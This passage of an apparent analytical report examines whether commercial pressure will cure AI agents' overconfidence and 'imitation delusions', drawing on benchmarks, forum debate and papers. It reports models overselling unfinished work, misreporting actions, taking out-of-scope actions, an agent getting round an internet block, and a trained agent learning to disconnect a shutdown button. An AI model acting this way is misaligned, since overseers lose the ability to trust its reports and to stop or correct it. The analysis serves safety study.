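Tests might reward confidence because customers like it. People get tired of an agent that asks too many questions. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, a speaker describes building an agent that made him press Enter before it ran each command on his computer. He says the obvious next step was to make it more autonomous, because anyone who wants a lot of work from AI would find it "extremely unpleasant to have to look over everything".

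This objection applies more to constant questions than to doubt itself. In the constructed decision, each question carries a penalty of 1, however many the agent has already asked. In practice, someone who has approved 200 harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it, and then the question prevents nothing. A well-calibrated agent asks less often, and people have more reason to read what it asks. But a customer trying it out sees only the questions and may turn them off.

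Some customers also want more criticism than they get. A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that many people don't trust AI to judge their work honestly, so they pretend that "some moron" wrote it and ask for a brutal critique. They would presumably pay for a model that gave them honest criticism without the pretense. But it is harder for users to appreciate a model admitting doubt about its own work than being frank about theirs. Someone who reads "I may have got this wrong" learns of a problem they might never have noticed, and may conclude that a rival model that didn't mention any doubt did the job better.

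The same thing can happen during training. If raters can't check answers, they may rate a confident wrong answer above a correct one with a warning attached. The developer would then be training the model towards overconfidence while trying to please its customers.

### What Greenblatt expects to improve

Greenblatt's essay, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, makes an unusually specific forecast. Greenblatt had been giving long and difficult jobs to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models often left work unfinished but described it as complete, and they almost never flagged work they might have done badly.

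He gave about a 70% chance that, in the year to April 2027, this behaviour would greatly decline or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. Both forecasts allow for models being given harder jobs as they improve. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

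He was much less hopeful about work that is very hard to check, where experts often disagree, no program can test the result, and judging an answer may be almost as hard as producing one. He thought similar faults would very likely persist there. He was "somewhat skeptical" that commercial incentives alone would fix faults that are harder to measure, but said he wasn't sure.

Greenblatt considers a narrower set of commercial incentives than this report counts as market pressure. He sets aside publicity, outside pressure and the wish to attract and keep staff, so his doubts don't show that concern for reputation would also fail to fix the problem. He also thinks companies might neglect the problem even when fixing it would be profitable.

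Greenblatt's forecast isn't about imitation delusions either. He thinks models oversell their work mainly because they were trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. When he asked a model whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically answered immediately that it hadn't, whereas a deluded model would have kept claiming success.

One of the two faults could even improve while the other gets worse. Reinforcement learning on real outcomes can reduce a delusion, while reinforcement learning with careless grading can increase overselling. A customer sees a confident false claim in either case, so a drop in such claims doesn't show which fault has improved.

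The part of Greenblatt's argument that does carry over is about how companies improve their models. They might collect better data for commercially important tasks that are fairly easy to verify, or train their models to excel at easily measured goals. He expects neither to help much with work that is hard to check. Better supervision on tasks where people mostly agree about the answer would help with some of that work. Methods that make good behaviour generalize to every kind of task could mostly solve the problem, if models aren't secretly working against their developers.

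Sellers face a similar choice with an imitation delusion. They could satisfy most customers by retraining the model on common requests, even if it never learned the general rule that would protect a firm during an unannounced freeze. If such retraining is cheaper than teaching the rule, competition favours it.

OpenAI acknowledges this imbalance in an essay published in September 2026, writing that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. The company adds that it could probably make its models better at mathematical research with more focus, but that it gives priority to work it considers more urgent. So even an improvement that a developer thinks it can make has to compete with other work for researchers' time.

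A seller can also gain from looking reliable without being reliable. Greenblatt found the Opus models worse in use than Anthropic's safety reports led him to expect. He attributes part of the difference to his unusual tasks and part to Anthropic relying too heavily on its own measurements. He says commercial incentives to understate problems might explain some of the rest. His evidence is mostly his own experience, which he concedes is unlike that of most customers.

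### How laboratory staff replied

The longest reply to the essay is from a commenter others in the thread call Sam, who says he is probably one of the laboratory employees Greenblatt is arguing against. He accepts that models oversell their work and says the essay persuaded him that they do so more often than he had thought. But he finds this less frightening than a model that pursues hidden goals of its own. He argues that overselling comes from learned habits, so developers can detect and measure it more easily, and that its main effect is to make models less useful for certain tasks.

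This is close to the market view, since sellers have reason to fix a fault that mostly makes a product less useful. But Sam still worries that developers will fail to make AI good at hard-to-evaluate work, such as AI safety research, when they badly need its help. His argument also depends on the setting, because the same invented permission might lead an agent to waste a programmer's afternoon or to erase a company's records.

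Boaz Barak of OpenAI agreed with Sam in the thread but was less reassured by the rate of progress. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that more capable models also behave better by several measures, but not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes. If developers halve the rate of some error in a year while customers triple the number of high-stakes jobs they give to AI, the number of those errors in high-stakes jobs rises by half.

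Greenblatt disagrees, and thinks the standard should depend more on how capable the systems are than on the stakes of each deployment. He also thinks faults of this kind could slow safety work more than they slow other AI research. But Barak's comparison is more practical for someone choosing a system for a particular job, because a lower average error rate does little to reassure a firm that has just started using the system for something far more dangerous.

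There is also some evidence that developers respond to complaints. Another commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports a conversation with a company that supplies Anthropic with training tasks. At least a month before the essay appeared, Anthropic had reportedly given its suppliers new rules to prevent some of the behaviour Greenblatt describes. The commenter also found the next model, Opus 4.7, better at finishing its work. This evidence is second-hand and anonymous, and the commenter calls it limited. It concerns unfinished work, one of the faults customers can most easily see.

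### Problems that customers can point to

Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) offers a way to separate the faults that market pressure affects from those it doesn't. A legible problem is one that company leaders and government policymakers can see or understand, so they are unlikely to allow a system's release until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow its release anyway. Dai notes that legibility is a matter of degree.

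The distinction also applies to customers. According to a notice recommending Greenblatt's essay to readers of the forum, companies mostly fix problems that customers can point to. A customer who can't tell good work from work that only looks good has nothing specific to complain about. Some pressure should still remain, according to the notice, because someone who switched to a better model might find their programs more pleasant to use and easier to work with, even if they couldn't say what had changed. This could reward sellers for better work in general, but would hardly reward them for removing a fault that the customer has never encountered.

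An imitation delusion can be easy to notice in one situation and hard to notice in another. An assistant that repeats a failed command ten times gives its user an obvious reason to complain. The same error during a rare freeze may leave a log entry that looks like any other approved deletion. If the developer fixes the first case, users stop complaining, and the developer loses the warning that the second might exist.

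Dai raised a related worry in the comments on Greenblatt's essay. Once developers have dealt with the faults people notice in easy tasks, AI systems might seem trustworthy but still be unable to solve the hardest safety problems, producing answers that convince both people and the systems themselves. This worry is mainly about ability, but a hidden delusion would create the same problem for a buyer, who would see a good record on ordinary work and have no reason to ask for more evidence.

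A company may understand a problem and still leave it unfixed because a competitor is about to release a similar product. Buyers can complain about an imitation delusion only after finding one, but checking for it is fairly easy. Before signing a contract, a buyer can test whether the agent becomes more confident that it has permission just because it has acted. If it does, the buyer has a specific fault to show the seller and a reason to withhold the order until the seller fixes it.

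## What products and developers have shown so far

Companies have competed to sell language models for several years, so researchers can check whether market pressure is working. If it is, newer models should give fewer confident wrong answers, ask more often when they lack a fact they need, and take fewer unauthorized actions. Researchers measure these behaviors separately, and the results are mixed.

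### Wrong answers given with confidence

The most useful series comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model can't search for answers and is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

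The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. It shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance. The test's overall score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

A model that never answered would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested in November 2025.

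The best score has risen quickly from the 4.8 that Claude 4.1 Opus got in that first round. By spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 33, according to Artificial Analysis, whose *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard from September shows GPT-6 Astra at 44. All three figures come from the same version of the test.

These scores seem to support the market view, but a model can raise its score either by guessing less or by learning more facts while still guessing as freely about the rest. Subtracting the score from the percentage of correct answers gives the percentage of wrong ones, which helps separate the two effects. The figures below are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

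| Model | Date of test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus because it knows far more. But when it doesn't know the answer, it is more likely than Opus to give a wrong one. Customers with ordinary questions would notice the improvement, while those whose questions went beyond the model's knowledge would be worse off. Some of the increase may come from the questions, since the ones a more knowledgeable model still can't answer are harder and may lead to more plausible mistakes.

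Google's models show why it matters to separate knowledge from guessing. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of facts recalled from memory, and 55% fewer on one that allowed searching. But The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes the model's score of 13 on the Omniscience Index mainly to greater accuracy. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points with the next release, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

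OpenAI's improvement came later and was just as abrupt. Its models' hallucination rate rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two had different limits on how long they could reason. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, at the same setting as GPT-5.6 Sol, cut the rate to 51% and answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly.

In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version that leaves out questions most models had learned to answer. On this version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, and its Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score. The published figures imply that Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, compared with 68% right and 22% wrong for Claude Fable 5.1.

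Developers can therefore cut confident errors sharply within one or two releases. But competition hasn't made all of them do so. Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models in September, despite its high hallucination rate. That ranking includes the Omniscience test, so it now penalizes wrong guesses, much as Kalai and colleagues had recommended for mainstream tests. The recent improvements fit their argument that such penalties would change what developers do, but could also have other causes.

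A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful either. On the older version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

### Confidence after finishing a job

An imitation delusion affects what a model believes after it has acted, so a test of agents that judge their own finished work is more relevant than factual questions, which test whether a model declines to answer when it should. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They attempted each task five times and rated their confidence after finishing.

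The agents got much better at the tasks over those two years but only slightly more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of reliability combines several qualities, including whether an agent gets the same result each time and whether rewording the instructions makes it do worse. Calibration was among those that clearly improved, especially in Claude models. The agents got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

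An agent can be well calibrated and still be no help in finding mistakes. Suppose it succeeds at 80 out of 100 jobs and reports 80% confidence in all 100. Its calibration is perfect, but a customer looking for the 20 failures would have to check every job. To reduce that work, the agent has to report lower confidence in the jobs it got wrong.

Of these results, the better calibration comes closest to showing that imitation delusions have shrunk. The agents rated their confidence with their own actions still in view, so a strong delusion would have pushed the ratings up. But any other cause of overconfidence would have done the same, and Rabanser and colleagues didn't test how confident the agents were in an informed expert's actions.

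Faulty tests can also make agents look overconfident. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. An agent could solve such a task, say so confidently, and still be marked as failing. Rabanser and colleagues left these tasks out of their main analysis, which improved most agents' measured calibration.

Rabanser and colleagues take the uneven progress as a sign that developers trained deliberately for calibration and safety. Customers do seem to want these qualities. The researchers cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

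But customers also buy unreliable products if they can check the results. According to Rabanser and colleagues, AI coding assistants became popular despite their faults because programmers review the code before using it. A firm that lets an agent work unattended has much more to lose from a confident mistake. A seller that gets most of its income from customers who check everything has less reason to meet that firm's needs.

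### Asking for a missing fact

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what a model does about a hidden variable. It takes 300 programming and database tasks and removes or obscures an average of 3.8 pieces of information in each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't say what counts as quick. The agent can ask a simulated colleague who knows the answers, and it has to resolve every gap to complete the task correctly.

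An agent often has to start work on a task before it can find the gaps in it. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

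| Model | Database tasks, all information | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, all information | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops look large partly because a single unresolved gap makes the whole task fail. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps would resolve all four only 14% of the time. But GPT-5.4 resolved only 23% of the gaps in database tasks and 27% in programming tasks, so it usually went ahead without the information it needed.

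The models failed for different reasons. The two GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. An imitation delusion could produce this behaviour. A model might pick 25 seconds as the limit for a quick pit stop, use it in its query, and then treat the query as evidence that the limit was right. But a model that never noticed the missing definition would behave the same way.

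In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. In those cases it hadn't mistaken a guess for knowledge, so more accurate beliefs about the missing fact wouldn't have been enough to make it ask.

These results don't show whether models are getting better at asking, because they cover only four models at about the same time. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.3-Codex on the database tasks and slightly worse on the programming ones, which is too little to establish a trend. Sellers seem to have seen some demand for agents that ask. Trinh and colleagues note that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, three popular coding products, already let their agents consult the user, but that the agents rarely did so at the right time.

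Training can improve this. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On these terms alone, a question is worthwhile if its chance q of hitting a gap satisfies

0.3 × q − 0.1 × (1 − q) > 0,

which means that q must be above 25%. The model also earned a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found, which made asking more attractive still.

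After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks kept back for testing. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that a repair may carry over to new situations, though the researchers had built the gaps in both kinds of task in much the same way.

The method relies on a list of what is missing from each task. Trinh and colleagues had one because they had created the gaps themselves. A firm whose managers approve deletions by phone would first have to realise that its records leave out those approvals. The rewards also don't depend on how much damage a wrong guess would do, so a developer would have to change them for an agent whose mistakes could do serious damage.

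### Acting without authorisation

Tests of unsanctioned actions give conflicting results on whether newer models are safer. In Rabanser and colleagues' airline tasks, the most recent models broke fewer rules, such as the ban on changing bookings without authorisation. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common involved charging or refunding the wrong amount. But each model had only 130 runs (five attempts at each of 26 tasks). Even if a model broke no rules, its true violation rate could still be about 2%, and possibly higher because the runs repeat the same tasks.

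OpenAI reported a much larger improvement on a test it designed after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it will go beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the finished product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That result is more reassuring the more trials there were. If there were 100, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

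In a simulated test by the UK AI Security Institute in September 2026, however, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested, out-of-scope act in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the institute cautioned that the model might have behaved differently if it suspected a simulation. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway, so such acts do not necessarily stem from delusions.

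The two results for GPT-6 Astra can both be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations. The institute's figure counts only completed acts, so a more skilful model could score higher without trying more often. Still, OpenAI got a perfect result on a test modelled on an incident it knew about, while outside testers found similar behaviour in another setting. We would expect this if developers mainly fix the faults people point out to them. A buyer should therefore give more weight to tests that the developer didn't design.

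### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

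The model wasn't on sale, so customer complaints can't have directly prompted the decision. OpenAI may have expected complaints, since customers who pay for work need to know what the agent did. Jain cited the company's own standard rather than a regulator's demand, so on the public evidence that standard was the immediate reason.

Recent incidents may have made OpenAI stricter. On 20 September, an agent in training got round a block on internet access, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after its monitoring system flagged the problem. It then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. But releasing a model that also exceeded its authority would have been especially embarrassing so soon afterwards, so market pressure may have added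 to the effect of the incidents.

The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release over a fault that customers haven't yet seen, but not how strict the standard is in general. GPT-6 Astra, the model with the high rate in the UK test, was already on sale, although OpenAI sells it with safeguards that the test left out.

The case also gives a reason to doubt that market pressure always pushes towards safety. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up before finishing a difficult task. Customers can easily see unfinished work, and Greenblatt had been more confident that developers would fix it than that models would stop overselling what they had done. But a model that is better at pushing through obstacles may also push past the limits people set. Jain said it was difficult to get this balance right, according to Digital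 Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

If more persistent models tend to respect limits less, selling the persistence customers ask for could make some unsanctioned actions more common. One model is not enough to establish that, and OpenAI still plans to investigate why this model was worse.

### How much of this could be imitation delusion

None of these results measures imitation delusion separately, because none compares a model's confidence in its own guesses with its confidence in an informed expert's choices. Falling hallucination rates therefore don't prove that developers have fixed the delusion, nor does a rise in unsanctioned actions prove that it has got worse.

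A delusion can't cause more errors of a given kind than a model makes, so the results limit how many it could explain. When Gemini 4 Argon fails to get a question fully right on the new Omniscience test, it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time. Delusion accounts for at most that 4%, and probably less.

The limit is much looser for tasks that depend on a fact only a person knows. Claude Opus 4.6 left 39% of the gaps unresolved in HiL-Bench's database tasks and 65% in its programming tasks, and GPT-5.4 left more than 70% in both. Many of these failures had causes other than delusion, as shown by Claude's admissions that it was stuck. But the theory predicts delusion in this kind of task, and newer models' better scores on factual questions are weak evidence of how they handle it.

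A low error rate also doesn't show what a model does after a rare wrong guess. For example, it might erase a backup because it is certain that it had approval when it didn't. Tests that stop at the model's first answer would miss such actions.

HiL-Bench would be a good starting point for a better test because its designers already know each hidden fact. A tester could check whether an agent becomes more confident that "quick" means under 25 seconds just because it wrote a query using that limit. Repeating this check with each new release would show whether the delusion itself is shrinking as companies compete.

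## Whether the repair brings dangers of its own

Even if such checks showed the delusion shrinking, a buyer would need to know how the developer had shrunk it, because market pressure might lead to a fix that creates a different hazard. The fix sellers have the most reason to use is retraining the model on the results of its own actions, which also makes it better at getting whatever the training rewards.

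### Acting as if later moves will be bad

Douglas and colleagues describe a second error that the same retraining corrects, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. A model with this error chooses its current action as if a weaker player would choose the later ones. Unlike a delusion, this is a mistake about the model's own future behaviour, and it tends to make the model too cautious.

This problem can arise when a developer trains a model on records of many players, most of them poor, and then asks it for a winner's moves. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a three-round game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever they pick afterwards. A player who opens with a diamond and picks a heart later always loses.

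Suppose the recorded players picked at random. Those who opened with a diamond still needed two more, so only a quarter of them won. Among all the winners, the share who opened with a diamond is

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

The other two thirds opened with the safe heart, and a model that copies winners does the same. Yet this model would win every time if it opened with a diamond, because it would then pick the diamonds that winners picked. It undervalues opening with a diamond because its estimate comes from players who picked at random afterwards.

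The model then plays games of its own and is retrained on the ones it wins. In these games, a diamond opening always wins and a heart opening wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that the model opens with a diamond.

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model that copies their winning games | 33% | 67% |
| After 1 round of retraining on its own wins | 50% | 75% |
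| After 2 rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After 3 rounds | 80% | 90% |
| After 4 rounds | 89% | 94% |

For a game with a single choice, Douglas and colleagues show that the probability of action a after k rounds of selecting for success is

π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) × P(win | a)^k,

where π_0(a) is how often the original players chose it. As k grows, the action with the best chance of winning crowds out the rest. They prove that longer games also end in optimal play, provided the original players sometimes tried every action in every situation.

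The researchers tested the idea on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games, then asked it to win against an opponent that moved at random. They then retrained it in two rounds on 10,000 of its own games. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5.

| | Moving first, asked to win | Moving second, asked to win | Moving first, not asked to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 0.5725 |
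| After one round | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 0.7250 |
| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 0.7675 |

The model improved at moving second even though it moved first in every game it was retrained on. The last column matters more for safety. After two rounds, the model scored higher without being asked to win than the original model did when asked, so strong play had become more of a default.

The cause is less clear from the experiment. For the model moving first, the measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This doesn't refute the theory, which predicts only that incoherence eventually vanishes, but the higher scores aren't evidence that incoherence had fallen either.

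Training that removes the delusion can therefore also produce a more effective agent, though the two effects need not happen at the same time. In the simple case that Douglas and colleagues analyse, one round of retraining on real outcomes removes the delusion, while incoherence may take many rounds to fade. In the padlock experiment, most of the delusion disappeared while the model opened hardly any more padlocks than before. A developer who wanted only honest forecasts could stop early, but a developer selling the model has little reason to stop while its scores are still rising.

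### Keeping a model weak on purpose

Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately keep both errors. A developer would choose training data that leads a capable model to act on mistaken beliefs about what it controls or which long plans it can carry out. The model could then do useful work while lacking some abilities that people consider dangerous.

The essay *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* gives an example of how imitation might keep a system corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or switch it off. A player tries to get a high score in a video game. In 1% of games, a supervisor presses a button that stops the player and sets the score to zero. The player can disconnect the button without penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually teach the player to disconnect it immediately. A model that predicts what successful players do would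 rarely disconnect it if the successful players in its training data rarely did.

Suppose one recorded player in 1,000 disconnected the button. Those players avoided a 1% risk, so they succeeded 1/0.99 times as often as the others. They make up 0.101% of the successful players, compared with 0.1% of all players. A model that copies the successful players will almost always leave the button connected.

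One commenter on the essay objects that repeated retraining would change this, and the formula above supports the objection. Each round multiplies the odds of disconnecting by 1/0.99, so after nearly 700 rounds the model would be as likely to disconnect the button as not. If the supervisor pressed the button in half of all games, ten rounds would be enough. The protection wears off fastest where people most often need to intervene. Another commenter argues that a model that had learned how the button works could disconnect it without any retraining if asked for a higher score than any in the records. The essay's author doubts this but accepts that it is partly a question for experiments.

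Keeping incoherence would improve everyday safety less than the example suggests, because incoherence discourages long plans whether or not they are harmful. In the card game, each diamond could stand for one step of a careful procedure for replacing a database table (make a backup, test it, then replace the table). Opening with a heart could stand for replacing the table straight away, which works half the time. If the recorded workers botched each later step of the procedure half the time, a model that copies their successes will take the shortcut in two cases out of three, even though it would have followed the procedure perfectly.

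Keeping the delusion is harder to defend. The model that deletes a table without approval and then erases the backup does so because of the error the developer would be preserving. False beliefs about what an agent controls are no safer. Some Claude models in Anthropic's misconfigured tests attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of an exercise.

A deliberately weakened model would also have to compete with stronger ones. A permission check outside the model can block a dangerous action without giving the model any false beliefs, and it stays in place if someone later retrains the model to be more capable.

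### The argument that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) see a much larger benefit in leaving an imitator as it is. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it should not take control and let everyone die, which would be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

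Much of their paper answers arguments that something inside an imitator could take over its behaviour. The AI researcher David Krueger suggested that a learner might settle on the rule "achieve this goal in the best possible way" because it may be simpler than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that the rule has to fit all the learner's records, and that even very careful human work looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to ensure success. Another argument is that an imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might pursue its own ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner inside a prediction only produces a plan as part of that prediction, and that no one has shown that any part of the system would carry it out.

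Cohen and Hutter draw a third argument from a story by Gwern Branwen, which describes something close to an imitation delusion. An imitator reads its own recent output, concludes that it is in a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless somebody sets it up. Even then, they argue, the imitator would continue the story as a human author would, and no human author can write a takeover plan that would work.

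Their argument depends on the imitator behaving like a person, and a deluded one doesn't always. Its actions may look normal individually but not as a sequence. In the slot-machine experiments, the deluded imitator often pulled one losing lever for 2,000 rounds, which the expert would almost never have done. A deluded imitator may also treat its guess about a permission as fact, whereas most people remember that they guessed.

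Delusions make an imitator depart from human behaviour, but they don't bring it much closer to taking over the world. A deluded imitator behaves roughly like a person who is convinced of something false, and many such people have always existed. A better objection is that nobody has ever had the chance to control all of humanity, so historical records can't show what people would do with that chance. This weakens any inference from history about what an imitator would do, whether or not it is deluded.

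The argument also covers only extinction. Engineers sometimes delete the wrong database, so a perfect imitation of engineers would have such accidents too, and a deluded one could cause more. Someone choosing a system to manage company records can accept Cohen and Hutter's argument and still have good reason to want the delusion removed.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion implies that training AI away from imitation carries a risk. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods, which developers train to be as competent, rather than as human, as possible. They want regulators to restrict the spread of such agents while treating imitators more leniently. Today's commercial assistants have already had some reinforcement learning, so the case for leniency does not fully apply to them. More training for success could move them further from the kind of system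 that Cohen and Hutter consider safe. How far should depend on what the training rewards, since rewarding one correct answer encourages much less planning than rewarding a year's profits.

### Learning to look successful

If a model can fool whoever judges its results, retraining on those results can teach it to oversell its work. Greenblatt suspects this happened with the Opus models.

Developers often try to limit this by penalising a model for moving too far from the imitator it started as, as measured by the KL divergence between the two models' choices. The reasoning is that the imitator will hardly ever do something people would never do, and the penalty will stop the trained model from doing it often.

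Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why penalizing a model for departing from an imitator can fail in new situations. An imitator that has never seen a situation can't rule out much about what people would do there, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. Reward training can then find those actions and make them common. The penalty may not prevent this, because the imitator already gave those actions some probability.

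The proof uses an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Suppose "behave like a person until some new event happens, then maximise the reward" takes Δ more bits to describe than "behave like a person". Before the event, both descriptions fit the records equally well, so the predictor must give the longer one at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one. After the event, the agent can therefore switch to maximising the reward for a total penalty of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and it does so extremely slowly.

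To test whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral play a teacher talking with a student. A copy of Mixtral without further training played the student. A program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The researchers capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

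With the larger allowance, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the teacher's allowance, but they made an imitator given the transcript predict more silence, so later ones used very little. With the smaller allowance, the teacher moved in the same direction but only partly succeeded.

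Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." The cap kept the teacher close to the imitator but apparently not to the people the imitator was copying. Another language model, comparing transcripts, chose the original teacher over the one with the 20-nat allowance in 88.7% of cases.

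The silences resemble a delusion, because the model treated a few silences it had produced itself as evidence about what sort of teacher was speaking. The experiment doesn't show how common such failures are in products. It used a crude reward and a model that is now old, and the result was rude but harmless. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's systems are too weak to test the full theory.

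One proposal starts from an imitator that asks for help. It keeps several plausible models of the people it copies and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person. Suppose it can't tell whether a firm has declared a freeze. One model gives the engineers a 20% chance of deleting a table and the other gives them 2%, so the imitator deletes it in 2% of cases. It holds back in 80%, the lower of 80% and 98%, and asks in the remaining 18%.

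This would be a useful safeguard during a freeze, but it doesn't cure the delusion. In ordinary periods, both models may agree that engineers delete tables in 20% of cases. The imitator would then stop asking and delete at that rate without knowing what the manager said on the phone, because it asks only when it is unsure what the engineers would do, not when it is unsure what they knew. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator.

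### Rewarding honest confidence

A narrower repair would reward a model for judging its own work correctly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model answer a question, reflect on the answer and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

The first term pays for being right. The second, called the Brier score, charges for confidence that doesn't match the result. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the model earns most by stating q = p, and its average reward is then

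p − p × (1 − p) = p².

The average reward rises with p, the chance that the answer is right, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model that is right half the time earns 0.25 on average if it states 50% confidence, but only about 0.01 if it claims 99%. Under a plain right-or-wrong reward it would earn 0.5 either way, so such rewards encourage guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also notes.

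Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information that the question's writer had. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

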